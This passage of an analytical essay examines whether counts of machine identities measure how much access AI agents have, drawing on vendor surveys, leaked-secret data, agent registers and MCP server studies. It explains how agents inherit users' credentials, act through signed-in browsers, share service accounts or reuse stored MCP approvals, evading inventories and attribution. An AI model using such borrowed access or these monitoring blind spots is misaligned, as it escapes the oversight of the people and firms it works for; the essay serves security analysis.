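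Respondents may instead have relabelled existing software as agents, or guessed. A manager who used to call a scheduled script a bot may now call it an agent, especially if the vendor has renamed the product. Or respondents may have counted each run of an agent, in which case 79 would be a modest figure. An employee who gives an agent four tasks every working day starts about 80 runs in a month. Those runs can all use the same login, so the count could be accurate without measuring access. The report doesn't include the survey question behind the 79, so there is no way to tell which explanation is correct.

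The figure of 30 looks even stranger beside an older edition of the survey. CyberArk's *Massive Growth of Digital Identities Is Driving Rise in Cybersecurity Debt* (2022) reported 45 machine identities per human in April 2022, seven months before the release of ChatGPT, so practically none of those can have been AI agents in the present sense. Taken literally, the surveys imply that organisations now have a third fewer ordinary machine identities per person than in 2022, despite four more years of moving their business to the cloud.

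The following table keeps the 109 and varies only the assumption about ordinary identities.

| Ordinary machine identities per human in 2026 | Agents per human | Agents' share |
|---|---|---|
| 30, as the 2026 survey implies | 79 | 72% |
| 45, as many as in 2022 | 64 | 59% |
| 82, as many as all machine identities in 2025 | 27 | 25% |
| 100, if the growth rate from 2022 to 2025 continued | 9 | 8% |

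The last row assumes that ordinary software caused all the growth between 2022 and 2025, which is probably too strict. Still, a reader who accepts the total of 109 can defend an AI agent share from 8 to 72 per cent, so the estimate of AI access can vary ninefold.

Two outside figures support the low end. Windows Central's *Microsoft doubles down on agentic AI* reports a Microsoft-sponsored forecast by the market research firm IDC of 1.3 billion agents by 2028. At 79 agents per person, companies with a combined staff of 16.5 million, roughly a tenth of the American workforce, would have that many already. If Okta's president was right that non-human and agentic identities would pass 45 billion by the end of 2025, the 1.3 billion agents forecast for 2028 would be less than 3 per cent of them. IDC may well count agents differently from the managers in the survey, for example by counting each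 design once and not every running copy. The value of *s* depends on how agents are defined, and nobody has fixed a definition.

The survey's figure of 79 AI agents per human identity is much harder to believe if "human identity" means a login rather than a person. CyberArk's 2022 respondents estimated that the average employee had more than 30 accounts and applications. With 30 logins per employee and 79 agents per login, the average employee would have about 2,400 agents.

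### The growth forecasts

Palo Alto Networks reports that organisations expect AI agents to increase by 85 per cent over the next 12 months, alongside the forecasts of 77 per cent for machine identities and 56 per cent for human ones. Help Net Security's *Machine identities outnumber humans 109 to 1* repeats all three figures as growth rates.

If the 77 per cent growth includes agents, today's 109 machine identities become 193 and the 79 agents become 146. Agents would then supply 67 of the 84 new identities, or 80 per cent. Yet about half of the respondents did not name AI among the main factors. A few firms with enormous numbers of agents could produce both the average of 79 and the 80 per cent share, even if the typical firm has hardly any. In that case, agents' share of identities would differ widely between firms, and nobody could use the count to rank them.

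The forecasts also fit badly with past growth. They imply that agents would increase by 85 per cent in a year and other machine identities by 56 per cent, from 30 to 47. The ratio of agents to other machine identities would therefore rise by a factor of only 1.85 / 1.56, or about 1.19. At that rate, going from one agent for every ten other machine identities to the present 79 for every 30 would take about nineteen years. Respondents would have to believe that growth in the number of agents was very rapid until the spring of 2026 and then slowed to near that of other machine identities.

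A simpler explanation may be that the percentages are shares of organisations expecting growth, not amounts of growth. Palo Alto Networks' blog post *How to Assess Maturity When Machine Identities Outnumber Humans 109:1* (2026) reports that 77 per cent of organisations expect the number of machine identities to keep climbing. The Story Thailand's *Palo Alto Networks* gives the Singapore results in the same form, with 85 per cent of organisations there expecting further growth. This reading would also explain the odd forecast for people, since it would be unsurprising for 56 per cent of organisations to expect more human identities next year. But the report clearly describes increases "by" these percentages, so either the report or the blog post is wrong. If the blog post is right, the survey contains no forecast of how much anything will grow.

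Other figures from the same company don't settle the question. The Story Thailand quotes one of the company's directors as saying that machine identities grow at nearly 40 per cent a year, about half the 77 per cent figure. Respondents to the 2025 edition expected both human and machine identities to double that year, which would have left the ratio at 82 to 1.

### What multiplies machine identities without AI

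The 2022 release attributes the 45-to-one ratio to IT projects in general, because every major project adds interactions between people, applications and processes, and each interaction needs identities. A hypothetical web shop shows how quickly these identities add up. Ten years ago it ran on one large program with one database account. Its engineers have since made four changes, none of which involves a language model.

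- They moved the shop to the *cloud* and split the program into twelve services for the catalogue, the basket, the invoices and so on. Each gets its own identity, so that a thief who breaks into the catalogue can't issue refunds.
- They run three copies of everything, one for development, one for testing and one for real customers. That makes 36 identities. (If they run in *containers* that get an identity each, the number over a month may be in the thousands.)
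- They set up a *build pipeline*, a chain of programs that tests each change to the code and installs it. The pipeline needs credentials for the code store, the package store and the cloud account, which makes 39.
- They *integrate* the shop with outside companies for card payments, parcels, email and tax. Each of the three copies needs its own key for each company, which adds twelve and brings the total to 51.

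The number of integrations can grow faster than the number of applications. Ten applications form 45 possible pairs, and twenty form 190. No firm connects every pair, but a firm that doubles its applications may easily more than double its integrations, and each integration normally needs a credential.

Build pipelines hold many machine credentials. GitGuardian, a company that searches for leaked credentials, examined data that malware called Shai-Hulud 2 stole from thousands of machines. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports 33,185 different secrets (the company's word for keys, passwords and certificates written into files) on 6,943 machines. Of those machines, 59 per cent were part of build pipelines rather than personal computers.

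The regional results of the 2026 survey also point to causes other than AI. In Singapore, 43 per cent of respondents named relationships with outside companies as a driver of growth, and 41 per cent named language models. TechRadar's *Identity breaches are on the rise, and are only getting worse* lists connected devices, bots and cloud applications alongside AI as causes in the United Kingdom. The ratios in the two countries, 107 and 100, are close to the worldwide 109.

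AI can increase the number of machine identities without any agent holding one. Suppose a developer asks a coding assistant for a booking website. The finished site has a database, a payment service and an email service, each with a key. The keys exist because of the assistant, but once it has finished, only ordinary software uses them. So the managers who named AI as a driver may be right even if agents hold a small share of the new identities.

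### Leaked keys before and after agents

Surveys can't separate these causes, and most vendors' telemetry doesn't go back far enough to compare the years before and after agents, but GitGuardian's does. GitGuardian scans every public code change on GitHub, the largest website for sharing code, and counts the new secrets accidentally left in it. The last column here shows its totals divided by its figures for active developers.

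| Year | New leaked secrets (millions) | Active developers (millions) | Secrets per developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 11 | 11.5 | 0.96 |
| 2022 | 14 | 13.3 | 1.05 |
| 2023 | 18 | 15.0 | 1.20 |
| 2024 | 21.4 | 17.1 | 1.25 |
| 2025 | 28.6 | 22.8 | 1.26 |

Leaks grew by about 24 per cent a year between 2021 and 2024, nearly doubling before coding agents were in wide use. In 2025, when agents spread, leaks grew by 34 per cent. Had they kept growing at the earlier rate, there would have been about 26.5 million in 2025, roughly 2 million (7 per cent) fewer than there were. The number of leaked secrets per developer rose in the early years and then levelled off, so the extra leaks in 2025 came with a one-third increase in the number of developers.

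AI probably helped to bring in those developers, so the table doesn't rule it out as a cause. GitGuardian counted 22 changes that people made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in January 2025 and 2.16 million in December. Over the whole year, the changes it could trace to Claude Code accounted for 0.4 per cent of all changes and 0.9 per cent of all leaks. Other assistants add to these shares.

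Leaked secrets are an imperfect sample of machine identities. They include only credentials that someone carelessly exposed in public, and GitHub now blocks many common types before they appear. A big company's internal certificates will never show up in the data. But counting leaked secrets doesn't depend on anybody's guess, and the data covers a period when "machine identity" could only have meant ordinary software.

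### A key for calling a model

GitGuardian also counts leaked keys for AI services separately, which seems to be the direct measurement that the surveys lack. It found 1,275,105 of them in 2025, 81 per cent more than the year before. Eight of the ten fastest-growing types of leaked secret were for AI services.

The keys still make up only about 4.5 per cent of the year's leaked secrets, and their increase of roughly 570,000 is about 8 per cent of the total increase. GitGuardian also puts AI at 3.4 per cent of the secrets it can match to a particular service. That would be only about 540,000 keys, and the report doesn't explain the larger total. Some of the 81 per cent rise may reflect better detection. GitGuardian added 105 detectors in 2025, many of them for AI services, and keys that it would once have filed as generic now count as AI keys. But when GitGuardian classifies secrets by machine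 learning, it puts 4.1 per cent in an AI category and calls this a floor, because it can't assign a purpose to many of the others.

A deeper problem with using these keys to count agents is that they give programs access to models, not the reverse. A key for an AI service lets a program send text to a model and receive text back, but it gives the model no power over the program's files or accounts. A greeting-card website that uses a model to write rhymes needs such a key, and so does a student's homework project. If either key leaks, a thief can run up a bill, but the leak doesn't give any AI system access to anything.

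The invoice agent needs a key for the model and credentials for the mailbox, the purchase orders and the payment system. A count of AI-service keys would include the model key, which gives the agent no access to the firm's records, but leave out the three credentials that do.

Some of these services are more closely tied to agents. Leaked keys for Brave Search, which lets programs search the web, rose more than thirteenfold, and agents are probably among its users. GitGuardian singles out the tokens of Coze, a tool for building agents, because they often carry broad permissions over the whole account. Even these keys show only that someone is building with AI, not which business systems what they build can access.

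The report's best evidence is its count of secrets in the configuration files of MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to AI agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common open standard. These files list the credentials that the tools will use, and GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in them. Among those that still worked, 14 per cent were connection strings for PostgreSQL databases, which combine an address with a login. Somebody put each of those there so that an agent could query a database, which is delegated access in the full sense. But 24,008 is less than 0.1 per cent of the 28.6 million secrets. Public files will miss most of what companies do in private, so the true share may be very different. Even so, files like these are a better source for a count of agents' credentials than keys to models.

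### Registers of agents

Companies can also count agents by keeping a register of them, and Microsoft has gone furthest in offering one. Its Entra Agent ID gives agents their own type of identity in a company's directory, so that administrators can tell them from service accounts. Its Agent 365, a control panel for agents, includes the register. According to Microsoft's *Agent registry convergence*, the register covers agents built with Microsoft's tools and with other companies' tools, and replaces separate listings on several administration websites. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Puts Agent 365 to Work* (2026) reports that each entry in the register Microsoft uses internally gives an agent's name, type, owner and status, as well as where employees built it and where they use it.

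With such a register and an inventory of all machine identities, a firm could calculate *s* by dividing one count by the other. Microsoft has published one of the two counts, quoting an official who says it has more than 100,000 agents on its own systems. The company employs over 200,000 people, so it has about one agent for every two employees, even though it builds and sells agents and urges its staff to use them. Five times as many agents would still be only two or three per employee. Microsoft would need about 16 million agents to match the survey's average.

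Microsoft doesn't publish its total number of machine identities, but we can roughly estimate what share belongs to agents. With 35 machine identities per employee, as in Sysdig's telemetry, Microsoft would have 7 million, and 100,000 agents would account for 1.4 per cent of them. With 109 per employee, the share would be below half a per cent. Both estimates assume that every agent has exactly one identity and that the register is complete. Agents that aren't in any register would raise the share.

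A register's total also needs careful interpretation. Employees can build agents in Copilot Studio, a Microsoft tool that requires little or no programming, and an agent that answers questions about the holiday policy counts the same as one that pays suppliers. The total also depends on which systems the register covers. In May, Microsoft (2026) announced a preview of a function that adds agents from other companies' clouds to the register. Like a new connection in a scanner, this can raise the total even if nobody has created a new agent.

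The number of agents also depends on whether you count each copy. Cowork, one of Microsoft's newest agents, had 58,000 active users within the company, according to Redmond Channel Partner. Counting designs gives one agent, while counting one per user gives 58,000. If Cowork can open each user's own files, the second number is closer to the amount of access involved.

In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes many of the standards that security staff follow, published a concept paper on identity and authorization for software and AI agents through its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence. The center asked the public, among other questions, whether the information in an agent's identity should be fixed or should change with the task. The answer could affect counts of machine identities. If the invoice agent handles 300 invoices a day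 and receives a new identity for each, it will use 75,000 identities in a year of 250 working days, compared with one if it keeps the same identity throughout. The paper is a non-binding request for comments on a possible project, so there is no agreed rule yet.

### Registered agents on Moltbook

Even with an agreed rule, a registration might not correspond to a working agent. Two public registers give an idea of how far the number of registrations can differ from the number of working agents.

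Moltbook is a discussion website, launched in January 2026, on which only AI agents are supposed to post. Within days it claimed 1.5 million registered agents. The security company Wiz then found that anyone on the internet could read the site's database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the 1.5 million agents had only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each. The site didn't limit how many agents a person could register, so anyone could create millions with a few lines of code. It also couldn't check whether an "agent" was an AI system or a person with a script. Roytburg (2026) reported the figures for Fortune in *Top AI leaders are begging people not to use Moltbook*, and Moltbook did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

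Later research supports Wiz's account. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) identified 18,651 owner accounts. Nearly a third had no followers on X, which may mean that people made them just to own agents. In an early sample of 22,020 agents, 31 per cent had names in a series, such as "MoltBot_1" and "MoltBot_2".

De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, collected the site's posts and comments up to 6 October 2026. About 185,000 agents, or some 12 per cent of the 1.5 million registered, had ever written anything. Activity peaked at 124,000 agents a week around the launch and then fell to less than a tenth of that. Yet the registered total almost doubled, to more than 2.8 million in a picture of the homepage in *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026). Accounts stay registered after their owners stop using them, so a cumulative count can't show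 a decline.

Each registration also came with an API key, so an inventory that included Moltbook would have gained 1.5 million machine credentials in a week. Each key only allows an agent to post, comment and vote on Moltbook. Many of the agents ran on OpenClaw, a program that Roytburg describes as having access to users' files, passwords and online services. That access matters far more, but Moltbook's count does not include it.

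When Meta bought Moltbook, one of its executives praised the site as a registry where agents are "verified and tethered to human owners", according to The Hans India's *Meta Acquires AI-Only Social Platform Moltbook to Boost Agentic AI Ambitions*. Wiz had found accounts for the owners but no check that the supposed agents were actually AI, though Meta may have added one since.

Moltbook was arguably a craze, and registration was free. The other register uses ERC-8004, a standard for listing AI agents on blockchains so that agents from different organisations can find one another and do business. Blockchains are shared ledgers, and these charge a fee for every new entry. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected all registrations on three blockchains up to May 2026 and checked what was behind them.

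| Blockchain | Registered agents | With a valid description file | With a valid file and a working address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 32,343 | 29.3% | 3% |
| BNB Smart Chain | 90,145 | 83.3% | 4% |
| Base | 50,985 | 26.9% | 15% |

In total, about 12,000 of 173,000 registrations, or 7 per cent, led to a service that responded. On BNB Smart Chain, most entries were properly documented but did not lead to a service that responded. On Ethereum, 48 per cent of the agents came from batch registrations, which made up 2.6 per cent of the transactions. Requiring a response is a somewhat strict test, since an agent can do useful work without a public address, but Xiong and colleagues conclude that most entries are placeholders.

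Company registers are probably better than this, because an administrator often has to approve an entry and nobody gains an audience by adding ten thousand of them. But employees do try out agents and forget them. Redmond Channel Partner reports that Microsoft's administrators use their register partly to find agents that are unused, duplicated or without an owner.

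## Access that agents use under someone else's identity

Registers like Moltbook's contain entries that don't correspond to a working agent. Conversely, some agents work in a firm's systems all day without an entry of their own. The third premise, that agents get their access through identities recorded as theirs, holds only if this is rare.

An agent needs a credential to do almost anything useful, but that credential can belong to someone else. The agent may run in a user's login session, act in a browser where the user is signed in, share a service account with other programs, or send requests through a server that holds the credentials.

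### Inside a user's login

A developer often runs a coding agent on her laptop under her own account, so the operating system lets it open any file she can open. Some of these files contain credentials. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) lists typical ones: an SSH key, which allows login to servers and code repositories without a password; a GitHub access token; a profile for the company's cloud account; and a token for npm, the public registry of JavaScript packages.

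An agent can use these credentials without anyone giving them to it. So can skills, which are add-on bundles of instructions and scripts for particular tasks. Many agent programs run skills directly on the user's machine, and *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) points out that a skill then has all the privileges of the program that runs it, with no separate approval for each credential. Security researchers call this ambient authority, meaning that a program has permissions because of where it runs.

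An identity inventory lists the developer as a human. It may also list her keys and tokens as machine identities, if its definition includes them and its scanner finds them. But they existed before she installed the agent, so the agent adds nothing to the inventory.

The services that agents use often can't distinguish them from the people whose identities they use, either. On GitHub, developers save changes as commits and use pull requests to propose merging them into a project. Commits by OpenAI's coding agent Codex appear under the developer's own login, and fewer than 2 per cent carry any marker of the agent, according to *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026). Developers also submit agent-written code themselves, as *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026) notes. Researchers looking for agents miss some too. In AIDev, a large collection of pull requests, *Agent or Human?* (2026) found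 an agent's identifiers in 5.0 per cent of those labelled human, and that figure leaves out agents that left no identifier.

The closest thing on GitHub to a count of agent identities is a count of bot accounts. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of 180 million code repositories, shows that such a count can miss many agents. Searches of pull requests and of commits found almost entirely different sets of agents, and studies that track pull requests by bots overlook what the census calls silent tools. All this evidence is about coding, mostly in public repositories. But coding agents are probably easier to find than other agents, because GitHub keeps a public history of who changed what.

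### In a signed-in browser

Some agents operate a web browser by reading the page, clicking and typing. For example, a clerk might sign in to her firm's payment website and ask such an agent to pay a list of invoices. When she signs in, the website gives her browser a cookie, a short string that the browser sends back with each request so that she doesn't have to log in again. The browser sends the same cookie when the agent clicks, so the website treats the agent's requests as the clerk's.

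This arrangement creates no account, key or token for the agent, so even a perfect scanner would find nothing new. The inventory lists the clerk as one human identity, so the agent's access is counted, if at all, in the denominator of the machine-to-human ratio.

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls this impersonation and contrasts it with delegation, in which the service issues a token that names both the user who granted the authority and the agent using it. An inventory that included these tokens could attribute the access correctly.

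Few developers help websites recognise their browser agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a review of 30 agent products, found that only 7 publish stable identifying details that a website can check. ChatGPT Agent was the only one that signed each request cryptographically, and the makers of another product advertised that it browses "like a human". A signature lets the payment website identify which product sent the request, but it does not add an entry to the inventory at the clerk's firm.

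### On a shared service account

A company might have an account called svc-reports, which an administrator created six years ago so that a nightly program could read the sales database. A colleague later connected a dashboard through the same account. This spring another colleague built an agent that answers managers' questions about sales, and gave it the same login because that was quicker than requesting a new one. The inventory has one row for all three programs, and the database log records their activity under the same account name.

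If the account keeps its old label, the inventory undercounts AI access because it records the agent's access as ordinary automation. If an administrator relabels the account as an agent, the inventory overcounts AI access because it includes everything the nightly program and the dashboard can do. Permissions belong to the account, so the inventory can't divide them among the programs. A second agent using the same login would not change the count.

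### Behind a server that holds the credentials

Agents that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP) often have no credentials for the systems they work on. The agent sends a request, such as a customer lookup, to an MCP server. The server logs in to the database with its own credential, runs the query and returns the result. The database checks only the server's permissions and does not receive the agent's identity (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026, *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*).

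The server could check its callers instead. Huang and colleagues describe three practices. Some servers don't check callers at all. Many ask a user to approve access once, then store that approval and rely on it for all later requests. A smaller number tie the approval to a particular caller and require a new approval for each different caller.

One stored approval can give several agents access. For example, a clerk connects an MCP server to the firm's messaging service and approves the connection, and the server stores a token. When a colleague's agent later sends the server a request, the server uses the token to carry it out without checking whose approval it was. It does the same for a third agent and an ordinary script. The clerk approved one use, the messaging service issued one token, and the inventory contains one server and perhaps that token, however many agents now depend on them.

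Developers have understandable reasons to build servers this way. The requests come through a model, which can't reliably pass along the user's identity, and an agent that stopped for approval at every step would be of little use. The protocol lets developers reuse an approval but leaves them to decide whom it covers.

Of the 6,137 servers that Huang and colleagues examined, 2,846 (46.4 per cent) had no authorisation or reused it across requests in an insecure way. This figure includes all servers that would let several callers share an authorisation, whether or not they actually have several callers. About 85 per cent of the servers had 50 or fewer stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes, so many may have hardly any users. But the problem was also common among the most popular projects.

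The credentials on these servers often belong to people. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers in which 88 per cent needed credentials and 53 per cent relied on API keys or personal access tokens that stay the same until someone replaces them. Only 8.5 per cent used OAuth. A personal access token lets whoever holds it act as the person who created it. An agent that calls a server using such a token therefore uses an employee's access through that server.

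### How common borrowed identities are

The most direct evidence comes from a Cloud Security Alliance survey of 228 IT and security professionals in January 2026, reported in *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026). The Alliance, a non-profit association, asked how an agent's identity is typically represented when the agent performs an action.

| Agents act under | Organisations | What an inventory records |
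|---|---|---|
| an application or workload identity | 52% | a program, which may or may not be the agent alone |
| a shared or generic service account | 43% | one account for several programs |
| a dedicated identity | 36% | the agent |
| a human user's identity | 31% | a person |
| unsure | 12% | |

Respondents could choose more than one answer. Excluding the 12 per cent who were unsure, the percentages add up to 162, so the remaining 88 per cent chose about 1.8 arrangements each on average. Each respondent described a whole organisation, so a company with 500 agents on dedicated identities and one agent in a secretary's login would give the same two answers as a company with the numbers reversed. The 36 per cent is therefore not an estimate of *c*, the fraction of agents' access that runs through their own identities.

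For the same reason, the data do not fully support Baron's heading that "most AI agents" borrow an identity. Baron also counts workload identities as borrowed, although a workload identity belongs to one running program, which could be the agent itself. The table does show that the third premise fails as a general rule, since more than two fifths of organisations have agents on shared accounts.

A few of the answers may be hypothetical. Eighteen per cent of respondents reported having no agents, but only 12 per cent were unsure on this question. Unless the Alliance left out the respondents without agents, some of them described agents that their organisations don't have.

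Another result in the survey comes closer to *c*, because respondents apparently gave only one answer. When asked how an agent's access is typically determined, 18 per cent said by the agent's own permissions, 23 per cent by the permissions of the person making the request, and 11 per cent by a shared account. The rest mostly named predefined rules (25 per cent), said nobody explicitly limited the access (4 per cent), or didn't know (16 per cent).

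Assume, as two crude simplifications, that every organisation has the same amount of agent access and that all of it follows the typical arrangement. Then *c* is at least 18 per cent, and at most 66 per cent if every answer other than "the person" and "a shared account" stands for access through the agent's own identity. An analyst who had counted the access of all agent identities exactly would still have to multiply it by between 1.5 and 5.6 to get the total.

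The Alliance's press release, *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), led with a different finding, that 68 per cent of organisations can't clearly tell agents' actions from people's. Baron writes that they can't do so "very clearly". The 68 per cent are all the respondents who didn't choose the top answer, which 32 per cent chose, so they may include some who can usually tell the two apart.

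In the same survey, 69 per cent agreed at least somewhat that they can trace an agent's action to its context or initiator. The two results are compatible because when an agent uses a clerk's login, anyone can trace its payments to the clerk, but it is much harder to tell them apart from the payments she made herself.

An earlier survey by the Alliance, for the identity software company Strata, covered 285 professionals in September and October 2025. According to Strata, 44 per cent of organisations authenticate agents with static API keys, 43 per cent with a username and password, and 35 per cent with shared service accounts. Cloud Security Alliance (2026) describes the first two as methods that organisations "use or plan to use", so those figures may include agents that do not exist yet. The Alliance's *Securing Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) reports that only 40 per cent of organisations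 in the sample had agents in production.

The percentage for usernames and passwords doesn't separate human logins that agents borrow from logins that an administrator creates for an agent alone. Usernames and passwords suggest borrowed logins, and Strata writes that teams share human credentials with agents.

### Agents that nobody registered

Borrowed identities would be less of an obstacle if firms kept a separate list of their agents and the credentials each one uses, but few have a complete list. *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), from the Cloud Security Alliance, reports that 21 per cent of organisations in the Strata survey had a register updated in real time and 32 per cent had one that was not. Another 32 per cent planned to build one within a year, 8 per cent had none and 9 per cent were unsure. For their registers, 60 per cent of organisations use a custom or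 standalone database, 42 per cent an identity provider and 34 per cent an internal list of services, so a firm may have several partial lists but no complete one.

Fifty-eight per cent of the organisations estimated that they had between 1 and 100 agents. At the 79 agents per human in Palo Alto Networks' survey, a company with two employees would have 158. The two surveys were about half a year apart, which can't explain a gap of that size.

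A third Cloud Security Alliance survey, for Token Security, drew 418 responses in January 2026. *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026) reports that 82 per cent of organisations had discovered at least one agent or workflow in the past year that their security or IT staff did not know about. This had happened more than once at 41 per cent of organisations, yet 68 per cent reported high confidence in their ability to see their agents.

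The Cloud Security Alliance's press release for this survey said in its headline that 82 per cent of enterprises "have unknown AI agents in their environments". The agents these firms had discovered were no longer unknown, though others may well remain. A firm that found one previously unknown agent among a thousand also counts the same as a firm that found two hundred. Some of the discoveries may not have been agents, because the respondents' category included workflows and the most common place for discoveries was internal automation or scripting environments (51 per cent), where ordinary scripts also run. Language model platforms came next, at 47 per cent.

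An unregistered agent may still have an identity in the inventory. For example, an employee who builds an agent in an automation tool may create an API key for it, and a scanner may find the key. The total *N* is then correct, but *s* is too low because nobody knows that the key belongs to an agent. The Alliance also raises the possibility that an agent works through existing tools and service accounts, in which case it is missing from *N* as well.

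The sponsor of each of the three surveys paid for it, helped write the questions and sells a remedy for the problem. Aembit and Strata sell products for managing agents' identities, and Token Security sells one that discovers agents. The Alliance's own analysts interpreted the answers, but many respondents admit they can't see well what they were asked to describe. The surveys are good evidence that borrowed identities and unregistered agents are widespread, but weak evidence of how much access they involve.

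### A thousand developers

A software firm has 1,000 developers and an inventory of 20,000 machine identities. The inventory includes five credentials on each developer's laptop: an SSH key, a GitHub token, a cloud profile, an npm token and the password to a test database. With these a developer can

- read and change 60 code repositories (120 possible actions, counting reading and changing separately),
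- view and alter 30 cloud resources (60),
- publish new versions of 10 packages (10), and
- read and change 5 database tables (10).

That makes 200 possible actions per developer. In January every developer installs a coding agent, which runs under her login and can use all five credentials. The agents' reach rises from zero to 200,000 possible actions (1,000 × 200), while the count of machine identities stays at 20,000.

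In July the firm gives each agent its own identity, with permission to read and change one repository, open pull requests and start the tests. The count rises by 1,000. But the agents still run under the developers' logins and can still open the files that contain the old credentials, so their access hasn't changed. In September the firm moves the agents into a closed-off environment without those files, and each agent can then do only the four things its own identity permits.

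| | Machine identities | Agents' own | Possible actions per agent | Possible actions, all agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December, no agents | 20,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| January, in developers' logins | 20,000 | 0 | 200 | 200,000 |
| July, own identities, old credentials readable | 21,000 | 1,000 | 200 | 200,000 |
| September, old credentials out of reach | 21,000 | 1,000 | 4 | 4,000 |

AI agents' reach fell by 98 per cent between January and September, but the firm's inventories show machine identities up by 5 per cent and agent identities up from zero to 1,000. Comparing the two inventories would suggest that agents gained access to the firm that year. The formula for total access, *A* = *N* × *s* × *w* / *c*, can't correct the January count. Agents have no identities of their own that month, so the numerator and *c* are both zero and the formula gives no definite value.

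The count for July is no better, because it is the same as September's even though the agents could reach fifty times as much in July. The risk fell when the firm took the old credentials away from the agents, and creating the new identities alone would not have reduced it. The inventory does not record that removal, because the developers still have the credentials.

A firm that governs its agents well may therefore report more machine identities than one that neglects them. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Who’s Behind That Action?* (2026) recommends that agents have "their own identities, not borrowed ones", and every firm that follows this advice adds to the count. Stricter designs add more. Ganesan proposes a separate key for each agent and each service, with limits that a named person has signed. With four services (GitHub, the cloud, npm and the database), the firm in the example would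 gain 4,000 keys instead of 1,000 identities, for the same narrow permissions. (Ganesan has published the design but not yet built a full version.)

An inspector who ranked firms by number of agent identities would visit the September firm first and might never get to one that had stopped in January. To track a trend in its own count, a firm would have to record which credentials each agent used before getting its own identity, and whether the agent can still use them.

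### Are dedicated identities spreading?

A defender of the counts can accept all this and reply that agents' use of borrowed identities is temporary. As companies give agents their own identities, *c* rises towards one and the third premise becomes true.

In January 2026, 36 per cent of organisations in the Aembit survey had dedicated identities for at least some of their agents, and 45 per cent chose a clear separation between agents' and people's identities as one of the things that would most help them use more agents safely. Large suppliers now offer tools for giving agents their own identities. Techzine's *Microsoft Entra eliminates identity risks posed by AI agents* reports that Microsoft released a broad public preview of Entra Agent ID and that its competitor Okta presented something very similar. Techzine's *Microsoft secures AI agents with Defender, Entra, and Purview* reports that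 Microsoft then set 1 May 2026 as the general release date for Agent 365, its control panel for agents. Gerke's *Microsoft verschärft die Identitätskontrolle* describes another preview, of a function that automatically creates, adjusts and removes agents' identities.

Most of this evidence concerns what companies can buy, and none of it shows how many agents have stopped using borrowed logins. The 36 per cent figure is a single measurement. It can't be combined into a trend with the Alliance's survey for Strata a few months earlier, which covered authentication methods rather than dedicated identities. The reply is plausible, especially for agents that companies build on Microsoft's or Okta's platforms, but less so for a coding agent that a developer installs on her own laptop.

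If the reply is right, the count will be most misleading during the transition. Suppose *c* rises from 20 to 80 per cent over three years, while agents' total access and the average access per agent identity stay the same. The number of agent identities then quadruples, although agents' total access hasn't grown. The distortion ends once nearly all agents have their own identities, because *c* can't exceed 100 per cent. After that, growth in agent identities would at least reflect something that agents gained.

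But *c* may never reach that point, because some careful designs deliberately keep credentials away from agents. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the research, describes systems in which an intermediary holds the credentials, checks each request against what the user approved and carries out the operation itself. If a hidden instruction misleads the agent, it has no password to leak. The agent may well have its own identity, with permission only to call the intermediary. The inventory would then list the agent correctly but record nearly all of its access under another identity.

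## What one identity is permitted to do

Even if an inventory listed every agent under its own identity, the count would measure access only if each identity had roughly the same amount of access. The fourth premise assumes this for permissions and, separately, for lifetimes. The assumption about permissions is hard to test because security reports use "access" and "privileges" for at least four different quantities.

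- *Permissions granted* are all the actions that the rules allow an identity to take.
- *Permissions used* are those that the identity exercised in some period, such as the last 90 days.
- *Reach* also includes whatever the holder can do with other identities' credentials that it can get hold of.
- *Intended access* is what somebody meant to delegate.

The invoice agent's owners meant it to do five things, from reading the mailbox to releasing small payments. To save time, the administrator gave it the payment system's ready-made "clerk" role, which also allows it to delete drafts, export the payment history and edit suppliers' bank details. Last month it released no payments and used none of these three extra permissions. The mailbox also contains an old message with a password to the customer database, and anyone who finds that password can use it to read and change 20 tables.

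| Quantity | Number of actions |
|---|---|
| permissions used last month | 4 |
| intended access | 5 |
| permissions granted | 8 |
| reach | 48 |

All four numbers belong to one row in the register.

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) give a more realistic example in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*. A coding assistant connects to GitHub with an older type of access token that covers all of a user's repositories. The assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can access. If the user asks for a summary of the open issues in one repository, the assistant needs only two tools, both read-only. The user has 50 repositories, so if every tool works on each of them, the token allows 2,000 combinations of tool and repository for a task that needs two. A narrower token, limited to reading that one repository, would also count as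 one credential.

### Administrators among the machines

Entro Security reports that 1 in 20 machine identities on Amazon's cloud has full administrator privileges. Its summary doesn't define "full", but on any reasonable definition a small minority of identities would hold most of the permissions.

Suppose a firm has 1,000 machine identities, 50 of which are full administrators. Each administrator has permission to take 10,000 kinds of action, and each ordinary identity has permission to take 20. (Both of these permission figures are invented.) The administrators then hold 500,000 of the firm's 519,000 permissions, or 96 per cent. Doubling the number of ordinary identities would nearly double the total number of identities but add less than 4 per cent to the permissions. Taking administrator rights away from 25 of the 50 administrators would cut the permissions almost in half without changing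 the number of identities.

Microsoft's figure is ten times as high. Its *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report*, which draws on more than 500 risk assessments, classifies over 50 per cent of identities as "super admins", meaning they have access to all permissions and all resources. Microsoft again reported more than 50 per cent the following year. Its data includes people as well as programs, and covers Google's and Microsoft's own clouds as well as Amazon's, so the two companies did not measure the same thing. Still, these differences would have to be very large to explain the gap between 5 per cent and 50 per cent.

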